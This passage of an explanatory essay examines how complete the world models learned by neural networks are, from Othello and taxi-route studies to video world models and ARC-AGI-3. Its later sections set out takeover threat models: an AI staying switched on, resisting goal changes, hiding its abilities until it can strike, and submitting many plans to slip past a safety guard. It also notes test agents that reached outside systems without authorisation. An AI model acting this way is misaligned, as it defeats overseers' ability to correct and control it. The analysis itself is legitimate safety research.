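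Linear probes, which only add up weighted readings of the network's activity, did poorly in 2022. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each square as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, not as black or white. Linear probes trained to read the squares this way were highly accurate. So a researcher can miss a world model by looking for the wrong quantities. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven kinds of network, including the larger language models LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also concluded that networks can learn the board from moves alone.

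### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each journey was written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns, such as "north, northwest, north". The networks never saw the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

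Three networks each learned from a different kind of route: the shortest path between two places, shortest paths that varied as if with traffic, and random wandering. All three did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they rated most likely was legal, and 96–99% of their complete routes were valid. On trips that weren't in its training data, the first network found the shortest path 97% of the time.

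But a network can pass the next-turn test even if it has learned almost nothing. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

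They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test uses two different routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination. The same turns are possible after both, so the network should accept the same continuations. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one.

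| Training routes | Compression (perfect = 1) | Distinction (perfect = 1) | Valid routes with a random detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Finally, the researchers drew the map that each network's routes implied. A program built each map from thousands of routes, adding a new street only when real streets couldn't account for a route. Even for the best network, the map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over other streets. Occasional random errors wouldn't explain this, because when they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real one.

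The pattern was similar in Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and still worked when moves were forced on it. One trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed as soon as moves were forced on it. Champions avoid most of the positions that a complete model would have to cover, so those positions are missing from their games.

### The same network, examined from inside

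In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) went back to the network trained on random wandering, examined its internal activity as the Othello researchers had done with theirs, and found a good map. They could read the taxi's position from that activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. Given the activity and a legal turn, a probe correctly identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

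The network also uses this map. The researchers edited its activity to place the taxi next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose, more often than not, the turn that would finish the trip from there. They also found a kind of compass, which encodes the direction of the destination with a typical error of 18 degrees. Without this compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

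The routes implied an impossible map because the network sometimes outputs a turn that is legal at another intersection but not where the taxi is. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the pattern for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. This happens mainly late in long trips, when the taxi is still far from its destination. Training trips typically started nine moves from the destination, but the trips used to draw the map started a median of 32 moves away. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of these longer trips.

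To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's pattern for the correct position after every move. The share of trips with an illegal turn fell to 2.7%, but success in the hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, and the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its position therefore explains much of the network's trouble, but probably not all of it.

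The 2024 conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17% in the one trained on varied shortest paths, though both had learned compass directions. Their training also most resembled real taxi traffic, in which drivers seldom visit a corner that isn't on the way to anywhere. The random-wandering network was trained on about 30 times as many trips as the first and three times as many as the second, so the variety of routes may not be the only reason for its better map.

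Changing what the network has to predict can help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a probe could recover 95% of street connections with this change, up from 82% without it.

For someone who wants directions, a network that has the right map but loses track of its position isn't much better than one with the wrong map. The difference matters for fixing the network, because one that loses track of its position on long trips may only need more training on long trips.

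### Kepler or Newton?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses, but he didn't have a law of force. Isaac Newton later supplied one, in which the pull between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also covers other motion, such as a cannonball's flight.

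Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a network would resemble. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then tested what it had learned:

1. They made up a small task whose answers depended only on the quantities in Newton's theory, which are the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
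2. They fine-tuned the network on the task, which means that they continued its training briefly on 100 examples.
3. They looked at how it extended the task to new orbits. A network organised around Newton's quantities should give similar answers for two orbits in similar states.
4. They repeated this with 100 different tasks.

The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

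They also fine-tuned Othello networks to write out the board. The boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which is what their training rewarded.

Two papers from February 2026 dispute what the orbit test showed. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was meant to measure. When they repeated the experiment, the forces predicted by the fine-tuned network had a correlation of 0.05 with the true forces on unfamiliar systems. When they left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activity, the correlation was 0.91. All the stars in the fine-tuning examples had the same mass, and the network lost information about speed and distance during fine-tuning.

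Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In the same paper, none of the networks trained on simulated supernovas predicted them well, and linear probes found almost none of the right physics. After fine-tuning, the predicted energies correlated at 0.71 with the true ones, because the network had learned to predict them during the test itself.

Still, a correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained, and the probe's force estimates were off by about 25% on average. Showing that the network uses the force to make its predictions would also require an intervention, like those in the Othello and taxi studies.

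Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a flaw in how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols initially carried no information about which intervals were close together, so the network had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. This makes distances hard to calculate, and forces depend on distances.

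Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each received. A network given 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while one given only the last two did the reverse. Two positions are enough to work out how a planet is moving, but not to trace its orbit.

The network that had learned ellipses also predicted better, because its predictions were less sensitive to small errors. Kepler's model would therefore score higher on prediction than Newton's. But an ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's path so far doesn't show where it will go if it fires its engine halfway round. A planner that may want to know this can calculate it from the force law by adding the engine's thrust.

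Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model was given a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they weren't told that the values were forces, so the test measured whether they recognised when to use the law.

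### One step and many steps in language models

A common way to test whether a language model follows a changing situation is to describe several boxes, move objects between them, and ask what each box contains. In 2023, researchers found that text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) failed this test. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track objects this way, and that they outperform humans on natural stories. The earlier failures therefore weren't due to a basic limit on what networks of that size can learn from text.

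Simulating a world is harder for a language model than keeping track of a story. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models used as simulators, describes tests in which a model is given a situation and an action and must produce the exact next situation. In a 2024 test based on text games, even the strongest models of the time often got this wrong when anything non-trivial changed. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes the player didn't cause, such as food spoiling while the player is in another room.

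Tests from 2026 in the same survey show that models handle one step better than many. Computer-using agents could fairly reliably identify what the screen would show after a single action, but were much worse at planning a whole procedure. In ENACT, a test about acting in physical surroundings, leading models scored close to chance when reasoning forward through several steps, while people remained highly accurate.

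### Worlds made of video

A language model learns about actions only from descriptions in its training text. Other systems learn directly how a scene changes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* divides them into two types. An observation-space model predicts the next observation, such as the next video frame. A latent-space model compresses what it sees into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change.

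A world model used for planning needs the agent's action as an input. Ordinary video shows what people did but doesn't include a record of their choices, so a model trained on it predicts an average over whatever people usually do next. This limits its use for planning until it is trained further on recordings that include actions.

The introduction adds that such a model doesn't need to capture every aspect of its surroundings. A compressed description is good enough for control if an agent using it can do as well as one that remembers everything it has seen and done. Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee this. A model that compressed every scene to the number 7 would predict its next description perfectly, but it would be useless for control because it couldn't distinguish one scene from another.

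**How long generated worlds last.** Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a video world that a user can move around in. Genie 2, from December 2024, usually stayed consistent for 10 to 20 seconds. Genie 3, from August 2025, produces 24 frames per second and, according to the company, stays consistent for a few minutes. It can retain details that have gone out of view for up to about a minute. This was a large improvement, because each frame is generated from earlier ones and three minutes of video contains more than 4,000 frames. But a warehouse robot on an eight-hour shift would need a model that still has the shelves where the robot left them that morning. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Genie 3 allowed only a narrow range of actions, couldn't reproduce real places accurately, and had difficulty simulating interactions between several agents.

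A learned world model can generate a consistent world whose physics is wrong. For Physics-IQ, a test from January 2025, researchers filmed real events, such as objects falling or liquids spreading. They then had video generators continue each film from its opening. A score of 100 would mean that a generated video matched the real one as closely as two recordings of the same experiment matched each other. The best generator scored below 30. Videos that looked more realistic weren't generally more accurate.

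IntPhys 2, a benchmark Meta published in June 2025, consists of pairs of videos that are identical until something impossible happens in one of them, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People pick out the impossible one almost every time. The video models Meta tested performed at or close to chance.

**What agents can do with them.** Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from June 2025, is a latent-space model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Meta used it to control robot arms in laboratories that weren't in the training data. Given a picture of the goal, the planner searched for movements whose predicted result came closest to it. According to Meta, the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65–80% of the time. So a model can be useful for a short task even though models of its kind do badly on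 a test of impossible events. Here, the model only needed to predict how the arm's movements would bring it closer to an object in plain view.

The Dreamer programs train an agent inside the model, on predicted events instead of real ones. DreamerV3, first described in 2023, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, but it gathered its experience by playing the real game. Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned its model from recordings of people playing and trained its agent only inside that model. In the real game, the agent then found a diamond in 0.7% of its attempts and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine one, in 29%.

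Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so even a 0.7% success rate shows that much of what the agent learned carried over. It also shows how far success falls over a long chain of sub-goals. The Minecraft test was lenient, because it used the same game and rules as the recordings.

Views generated by a world model don't always help an agent that already has some understanding of a scene. *WorldMAP* (2026) compares systems that predict a robot's path from an image. One of them, MindJourney, adds generated views to a language model's input. When used with o3, it did worse on all three measures than o3 alone. WorldMAP's own system instead uses generated views to train a path predictor in advance, and it had the smallest average error along the path and the smallest error at the end point. Generated views were apparently more useful for training the predictor than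 as extra input about the robot's current scene.

### Learning the rules by playing

Most of these video systems learned from large collections of recordings, but an agent in an unfamiliar place has to gather its own data, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test of this ability, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to learn what the actions do by trying them, guess the goal, and then reach it.

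For example, a player might press a key and see a coloured square move, then find that the square stops at some colours and passes through others. A good player presses keys to test which of the possible rules is right. These key presses are interventions in the sense used earlier, so the player can learn things from them that it couldn't learn by watching.

An early version of ARC-AGI-3 had six games with eight to ten levels each. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each new level added new mechanics, so a player couldn't rely on repeating what had worked before. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the planned full test at more than 1,000 levels in more than 150 environments. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the scoring should make it possible to compare how efficiently people and machines use their actions. The score therefore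 depends on more than the share of games solved.

People can solve all the environments. The best scores by AI systems rose quickly in 2026:

| Date | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

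The foundation published both September results on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation treats the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, as the fair comparison. The other set-up uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps from earlier in a long session. Both set-ups used the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it.

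A likely reason is that a game can last for hundreds of moves, and a player that loses track of what its early moves revealed has to discover the rules again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent can keep part of its world model outside the network, in a map, a file of notes or a small program that simulates its surroundings. People can inspect that part, but a test of the network alone would miss it and so underestimate how much of the world the whole system models.

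These results make it hard to argue that AI systems can't work out unknown rules by experiment. In six months, the best score on the standard set-up went from almost nothing to well over half. But the games are much kinder than the open world in several ways:

- **The rules are few and learnable.** People designed each game so that other people could solve it. Nobody has arranged for the causes of a disease or a recession to be simple enough to find.
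- **Trying things is cheap.** In the early version, a system could take up to 96,000 steps in one game, and a bad move did no lasting harm. A new drug can injure the person who tries it.
- **The world waits.** A game changes only when the player acts, so the player can think for as long as it likes.
- **Everything relevant is in the game.** If fish are dying in a river, the cause may be a factory 50 kilometres upstream that nobody has thought to check.
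- **There is a goal, and it is reachable.** A player who hasn't won yet knows that some sequence of actions will work.

A system that succeeds in many such games can build small models quickly, but it may not be able to combine thousands of them into one model of a city, where traffic, prices and gossip affect each other.

### Coverage, accuracy and generalisation

How much of the world a model covers depends mostly on its training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a network learns the structure of the world to the extent that its data require it. Text covers only what people found worth describing, so language models learn something like a set of rough, partly contradictory descriptions. Networks get much closer to a full model of a domain when the records are dense, as they are for randomly generated Othello games and for weather and protein structures, the two best-known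 practical successes. None of the models in this section covers more than a small part of the world.

Even nearly perfect accuracy over one step can be weak evidence that a network has learned a good world model, as the taxi and orbit networks show. Tests are more informative when they require predictions over many steps, or of a quantity that the training didn't reward. Networks usually score lower on these tests, though some of the drop comes from poor use of a good model, or from the test itself.

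**Generalisation** is the least developed of the three. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two senses of having a world model. In the weak sense, researchers can read the state of the world from a network's activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, affect what the network does, and work in new situations. The book finds that language models mostly have world models in the weak sense. The taxi network trained on random wandering comes close to the strong sense on familiar trips, but it falls short on long trips in the same city. The theorem that general agents contain models implies that a system with close to the best achievable chance of reaching a wide range of long goals would need accurate probabilities throughout its world. No test described here shows a system with such probabilities outside a small, closed world.

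## How complete a model would have to be for a system to be dangerous

To harm people, an AI system needs an accurate model of only the things its plan depends on. Similarly, a burglar can rob a house without a map of the whole city if she knows when the house is empty and which window doesn't lock. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems without authorisation, which shows that harm does not require a complete model.

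Taking control of the world from people who resist would require far more, but because this is a contest, success would depend on how the system's model compares with theirs. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the best-known argument of this kind. It claims that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours would defeat us for the same reason that a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one. It doesn't claim that the superintelligence would know everything. The modern army would win because it had better technology, even though its commander couldn't predict what each enemy soldier would do or what the weather would be in a month.

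### Sub-goals that help with almost any goal

According to MIRI, a capable system would pursue certain sub-goals almost regardless of its final goal. Resources and influence help with most goals. So does staying switched on, because a system that is off can't work towards anything. The system would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would stop pursuing its current goal if they did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds another sub-goal, which is to learn about the system's surroundings, including the people in them.

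These sub-goals reduce how much a system has to predict. A traveller who doesn't know where her employer will send her can still renew her passport and save money, because both will help wherever she goes. Similarly, a system that can't tell which plan will work in two years can gather what most plans would need.

But a useful sub-goal may not be worth pursuing. An agent with a 99% chance of making tea can gain at most one percentage point by acquiring more kettles. If it expects people to switch it off for trying, it has a good reason not to. The argument is more convincing for goals that are very large or never finished, such as making as much money as possible. MIRI replies that companies want AI that can complete long, difficult tasks, and that such a system must keep overcoming obstacles, including people who get in its way.

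The system's model also has to include the obstacle. MIRI's example of a system that relentlessly pursues a goal is Stockfish, which captures pieces and restricts its opponent's options because this helps it win. But Stockfish never resists when someone closes the program, because its model contains only a chessboard. To protect itself, a system would have to represent that it runs on computers and that people can turn them off. This is easy for a language model, whose training text covers both facts. Evading people for years would take a much better model of how they monitor computers and what makes them suspicious.

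### Plans that tolerate errors

A planner can often avoid depending on things it can't predict. One commenter on the post by Heninger and Johnson pointed out that people deal with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. A farmer who can't forecast next summer's rain can build a reservoir. Another commenter argued that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't rely on unpredictable things. As Bengio and colleagues note, an agent doesn't need the best plan, because several will usually be good enough.

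MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to work. If it made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.

A failed attempt can end the effort, though. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the system caught and shut down. Its overall chance of success is then at most 20% (5 ÷ 25), however many attempts it makes. MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid this problem by hiding its abilities until it can strike decisively. To do that, it would need an accurate model of the people watching it, and it couldn't practise the strike on them without revealing what it was doing.

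### How much room there is above people

MIRI argues that nothing special about the human level stops AI from improving. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, while engineers can often give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and surpassed every human player in three days.

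This is good evidence that people aren't close to the limit in every task. But Go, like chess, is easy to practise, and MIRI accepts that the real world is slower. It imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do about 200 years of thinking each week. They would still have to wait for experiments, though MIRI expects careful planning and simulation to reduce the number they need.

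Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a superintelligence might not be much better than people at a particular task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, like forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. They accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room for improvement on human performance.

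A commenter on the post, which appeared on the forum LessWrong, objected that it confused whether a superintelligence would know everything with how far it would surpass people. He believes it would surpass people by a long way without knowing everything. His example is an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart people could do working at 100 times human speed with trillions of robot bodies. This AI couldn't predict next year's weather either, but it would be far more powerful than humanity.

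He is right that a limit on prediction doesn't show how close people are to it. But it does restrict how far a superintelligence could surpass people at the task it applies to, since nobody can be much better than average at a task that everyone must do badly. The outcome of a conflict therefore depends on which tasks decide it. A superintelligence would look for tasks that can be done much better than people do them, such as designing technology or finding flaws in software. Its opponents would prefer tasks where extra intelligence helps little, such as ones where they can choose at random, as in matching pennies.

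### Does a short horizon prevent a decisive advantage?

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligences would predict and plan only modestly better than people. Because it treats predicting and planning as the main purpose of intelligence, it argues that machines are unlikely to outsmart and manipulate us. It adds that people could use machines that don't act on their own to compete intellectually with superintelligences.

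The argument infers a small lead over people from small gains per doubling of computing power, but small gains can add up to a large lead. If each doubling adds one day to a forecast, a machine that is 20 doublings ahead of people forecasts 20 days further. Estimating the lead requires knowing how well people forecast now, which the paper's experiments didn't measure.

The conclusion that machines couldn't far outperform us is even weaker. By the paper's own account, a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading. This short horizon is enough because the machine can trade, see the new prices, and trade again. So an agent that can't predict far ahead may still gain a decisive advantage wherever it can act more often or respond faster than its rivals.

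Trading also shows why such an advantage may not last or spread. Rivals can buy the same computers, and a program that dominates a market can't stop a regulator from closing that market. People can also use other machines as tools, as the paper points out. If those tools are nearly as good as the system they are up against, its lead over people is small. But the tools have to be trustworthy and available in time. If AI takes several years to go from matching experts to far surpassing them, defenders have time to prepare, but if it takes a few weeks, they may have no comparable tools when they need them.

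### Two rivals with incomplete models

An example shows when a slightly better model leads to a reliable win. Mia and Leo each sell ice cream, and every morning each chooses between the beach and the park. Only one will be busy, and nobody can be certain which, because it depends on thousands of people's plans. Leo checks the weather forecast and chooses the busy place 60% of the time. Mia checks both the forecast and the school calendar, and she is right 65% of the time. Suppose their mistakes are independent and there are always enough customers for both.

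| Days | Mia's average lead in good days | Chance that Mia is ahead (counting a tie as half) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 100 | 5 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99% |

Mia's average lead grows in proportion to the number of days, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Her model is still very incomplete, and she goes to the wrong place about one day in three, but after 1,000 days she is almost certainly ahead.

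A large enough piece of luck can cancel Mia's advantage. Suppose that on the last day the town draws lots for a festival contract worth 200 good days. Whoever wins the draw will almost certainly finish ahead, so Mia's chance drops to 50%. If the contract is worth only 30 good days, her chance is still 91%.

A low ceiling on accuracy has a similar effect. Suppose the crowds are so fickle that even the best possible model is right only 60.5% of the time. A superintelligence with that model would have a 59% chance of being ahead of Leo after 1,000 days, the same as Mia after ten. Its advantage per decision is a tenth of hers, so it needs 100 times as many decisions to be equally likely to be ahead.

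Mia's lead also depends on what the two sellers do with what they learn. It grows faster if she spends her extra earnings on a second van, and stops growing if Leo starts following her to work.

The number of decisions therefore matters as much as the size of the advantage. A trading program may make 1,000 decisions in a morning, but a government may decide only once in a generation whether to go to war. A system with a slightly better model could reliably beat people at trading but have only slightly better than an even chance of winning a conflict that depended on one or two uncertain events. To win such a conflict reliably, it would need a much larger advantage in each decision, or a way to break the conflict into many smaller ones.

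### Limits on prediction and rapid gains

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be because long-range prediction is difficult. Sotala responds that this limit matters less than it seems to.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but he sees no reason for them to be close to the human level. Human intelligence depends on accidents of biology, such as how much energy the brain uses and how fast neurons send signals. It would be a strange coincidence if these limited us at just the point where more intelligence stopped being useful.

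He agrees that no AI could write a single plan for conquering the world that allowed for every possibility. But experts can't work out a winning strategy from the first move of most games either, and they still beat novices because they respond better to each new position. This is a reply to the argument that a system that can't plan far ahead would have only a small advantage. It depends on the kind of feedback described earlier, because the system has to be able to observe and respond as the conflict goes on.

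As evidence that there is room for improvement, he cites the forecasting tournament whose best participants could see about three times as far ahead as the others. The organisers scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the score for always saying 50%. After the first year the best forecasters scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. That is like giving the correct answer a probability of 65% each time instead of 57%. The best forecasters also did better than professional analysts with access to classified information.

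People can typically imagine a chain of events with only about three causes and six steps, according to research that Sotala cites. He thinks an AI with a larger working memory could consider many more causes at once and correct its model when a forecast failed. This is plausible, but the tournament doesn't show how much better than the best forecasters an AI could be.

Sotala also concludes that an AI could plausibly become a dominant power within days or weeks, because he finds no reason it must take longer. This part of his argument is much weaker. Failing to find a minimum time doesn't make a short time likely. He argues that an AI could learn software and mathematics largely without outside help, and learn about people from recordings and online conversations. But he accepts that physics would probably require new experiments, and recordings can't show how people would react to something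 no one has tried. He also leaves aside the possibility that other AI systems might exist by then and could detect the new one.

### What chess does and doesn't show

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the lesson from chess that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. Yet AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish in one series, and it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Experts can understand most of its moves.

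According to the post, superintelligence would probably look similar in other fields. If asked to design a fusion power plant, it would do what people do, but faster and with fewer mistakes. It would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations, and choose experiments to improve its design.

People could lose to a superintelligence even if they could understand what it did. Grandmasters can understand most of AlphaZero's moves and would lose to it anyway. A system could also take control using familiar methods, such as earning money, finding flaws in software and persuading people, if it were much better at them than anyone else.

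More importantly, the post claims that AlphaZero would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. Chess ratings predict how often one player will beat another. The post puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at 2,500, and it estimates that losing a pawn costs a player about 200 points. A queen is worth around ten pawns, so AlphaZero would play as if its rating were 1,500. The grandmaster would score more than 99% of the points under the standard rating formula.

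This is a calculation, not the result of any games. The effect of a missing piece probably varies with the players, since weaker players make more mistakes for a strong opponent to exploit. A program trained to play without a queen might also do much better than one trained to play with equal pieces. Still, a large enough advantage in resources can outweigh a large advantage in skill, and an AI with no factories or armies of its own would start with a large disadvantage in resources.

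Chess players, though, can't bring in extra pieces from outside the game, whereas an AI might acquire resources before any conflict began. MIRI expects companies to give AI systems wide access because they want the systems to have large effects. The lesson also depends on the game. A commenter pointed out that tic-tac-toe leaves a superintelligence no room to outplay people, while chess leaves some and Go more. The real world offers more options than Go, which suggests that superior skill might be worth more there than in chess. But the real world also involves more luck and more slow processes, so three board games are a poor basis for estimating how much more skill would be worth.

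### Safety proposals that need a world model

A world model that people use to prevent harm may need to be more complete than one that an AI uses to cause it. The AI can choose a plan that uses the parts of the world it understands, while people have to recognise the danger in whatever plan it chooses.

Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a world model with a formal definition of safety. A separate program checks a proof that, in that model, an AI's behaviour will be safe or the chance of harm will stay below some limit.

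A model used to prove that a system is safe can leave a lot out, but it must not rule out anything dangerous that could really happen. For example, engineers who want to prove that a crane won't drop its load don't have to predict next week's wind if their proof covers every wind speed up to 70 km/h. But that proof doesn't cover a gust of 90 km/h, or a loose bolt that the model treats as tight. Allowing for a wider range of conditions makes the guarantee stronger but harder to prove, and if the model allowed for everything imaginable, the engineers couldn't prove that any lift was safe.

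The method therefore suits machines whose surroundings engineers can describe and limit. An AI that advises a government is much harder to cover, because someone would have to work out reliable limits on how millions of people might respond to its advice. They would also have to define harm exactly, and Bengio and colleagues write that it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case.

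Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it, relies on probabilities instead of proofs. Its world model would consist of many theories about what causes what, weighted by how simple they are and how well they fit the data, as in Solomonoff induction. A neural network would then estimate the weighted average of their predictions.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, but one predicts that an action is harmless and the other gives it a 10% chance of killing someone. A system that relied on a single theory might use the harmless prediction, but Scientist AI would average the two and put the risk at 5%. As a guard for another AI, it would block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a set threshold, such as 1%. It would also consider different interpretations of a safety rule, and could reject an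 action that broke the rule under any plausible interpretation.

Given the two hospitals' identical records, such a system would at least report its uncertainty about the drug. Bengio and colleagues say their system's answers would approach the correct probabilities as its computing power grew. Those probabilities are correct only relative to the available data, so the answers can still be far from the truth when the data are poor.

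The preference for simple theories can also make a dangerous action look safe. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory that predicts harm gets only about a thousandth of the total weight if it needs ten more bits than a harmless one that fits the data equally well. Even if the harmful theory predicts that an action is certain to kill someone, the estimated risk is only about 0.1%, and a guard with a 1% threshold would allow the action. How many bits a theory needs depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this language is an important question.

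With limited computing power, the system might never find the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to exploring a landscape in which the best theories are mountains that an explorer can miss. They suggest reporting how uncertain each estimate is, though this may not reveal a theory the search never found. Researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and no one has shown that they work at the scale of today's largest AI systems.

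The AI may also search for the guard's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the AI it is guarding. But even a very good guard makes some errors. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and an AI can submit 1,000 independent harmful plans, at least one will get through 63% of the time. If people instead shut the AI down the first time the guard catches it, the AI's chance of getting one through is 0.1%. A guard's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how people respond to its alarms, and frequent false alarms would make them less willing to act.

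Two of MIRI's general objections to current safety work apply here. An AI may behave differently once it has a real chance to take over, so a guard that learned from earlier, weaker systems may have no relevant data at that point. And even if one company uses a guard, another can still build a dangerous system without one.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim their guard would guarantee absolute safety, and they say laws and international treaties are also needed. One reason is that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, and telling it what happened. A world model good enough to warn people about dangerous plans could also help someone make them.
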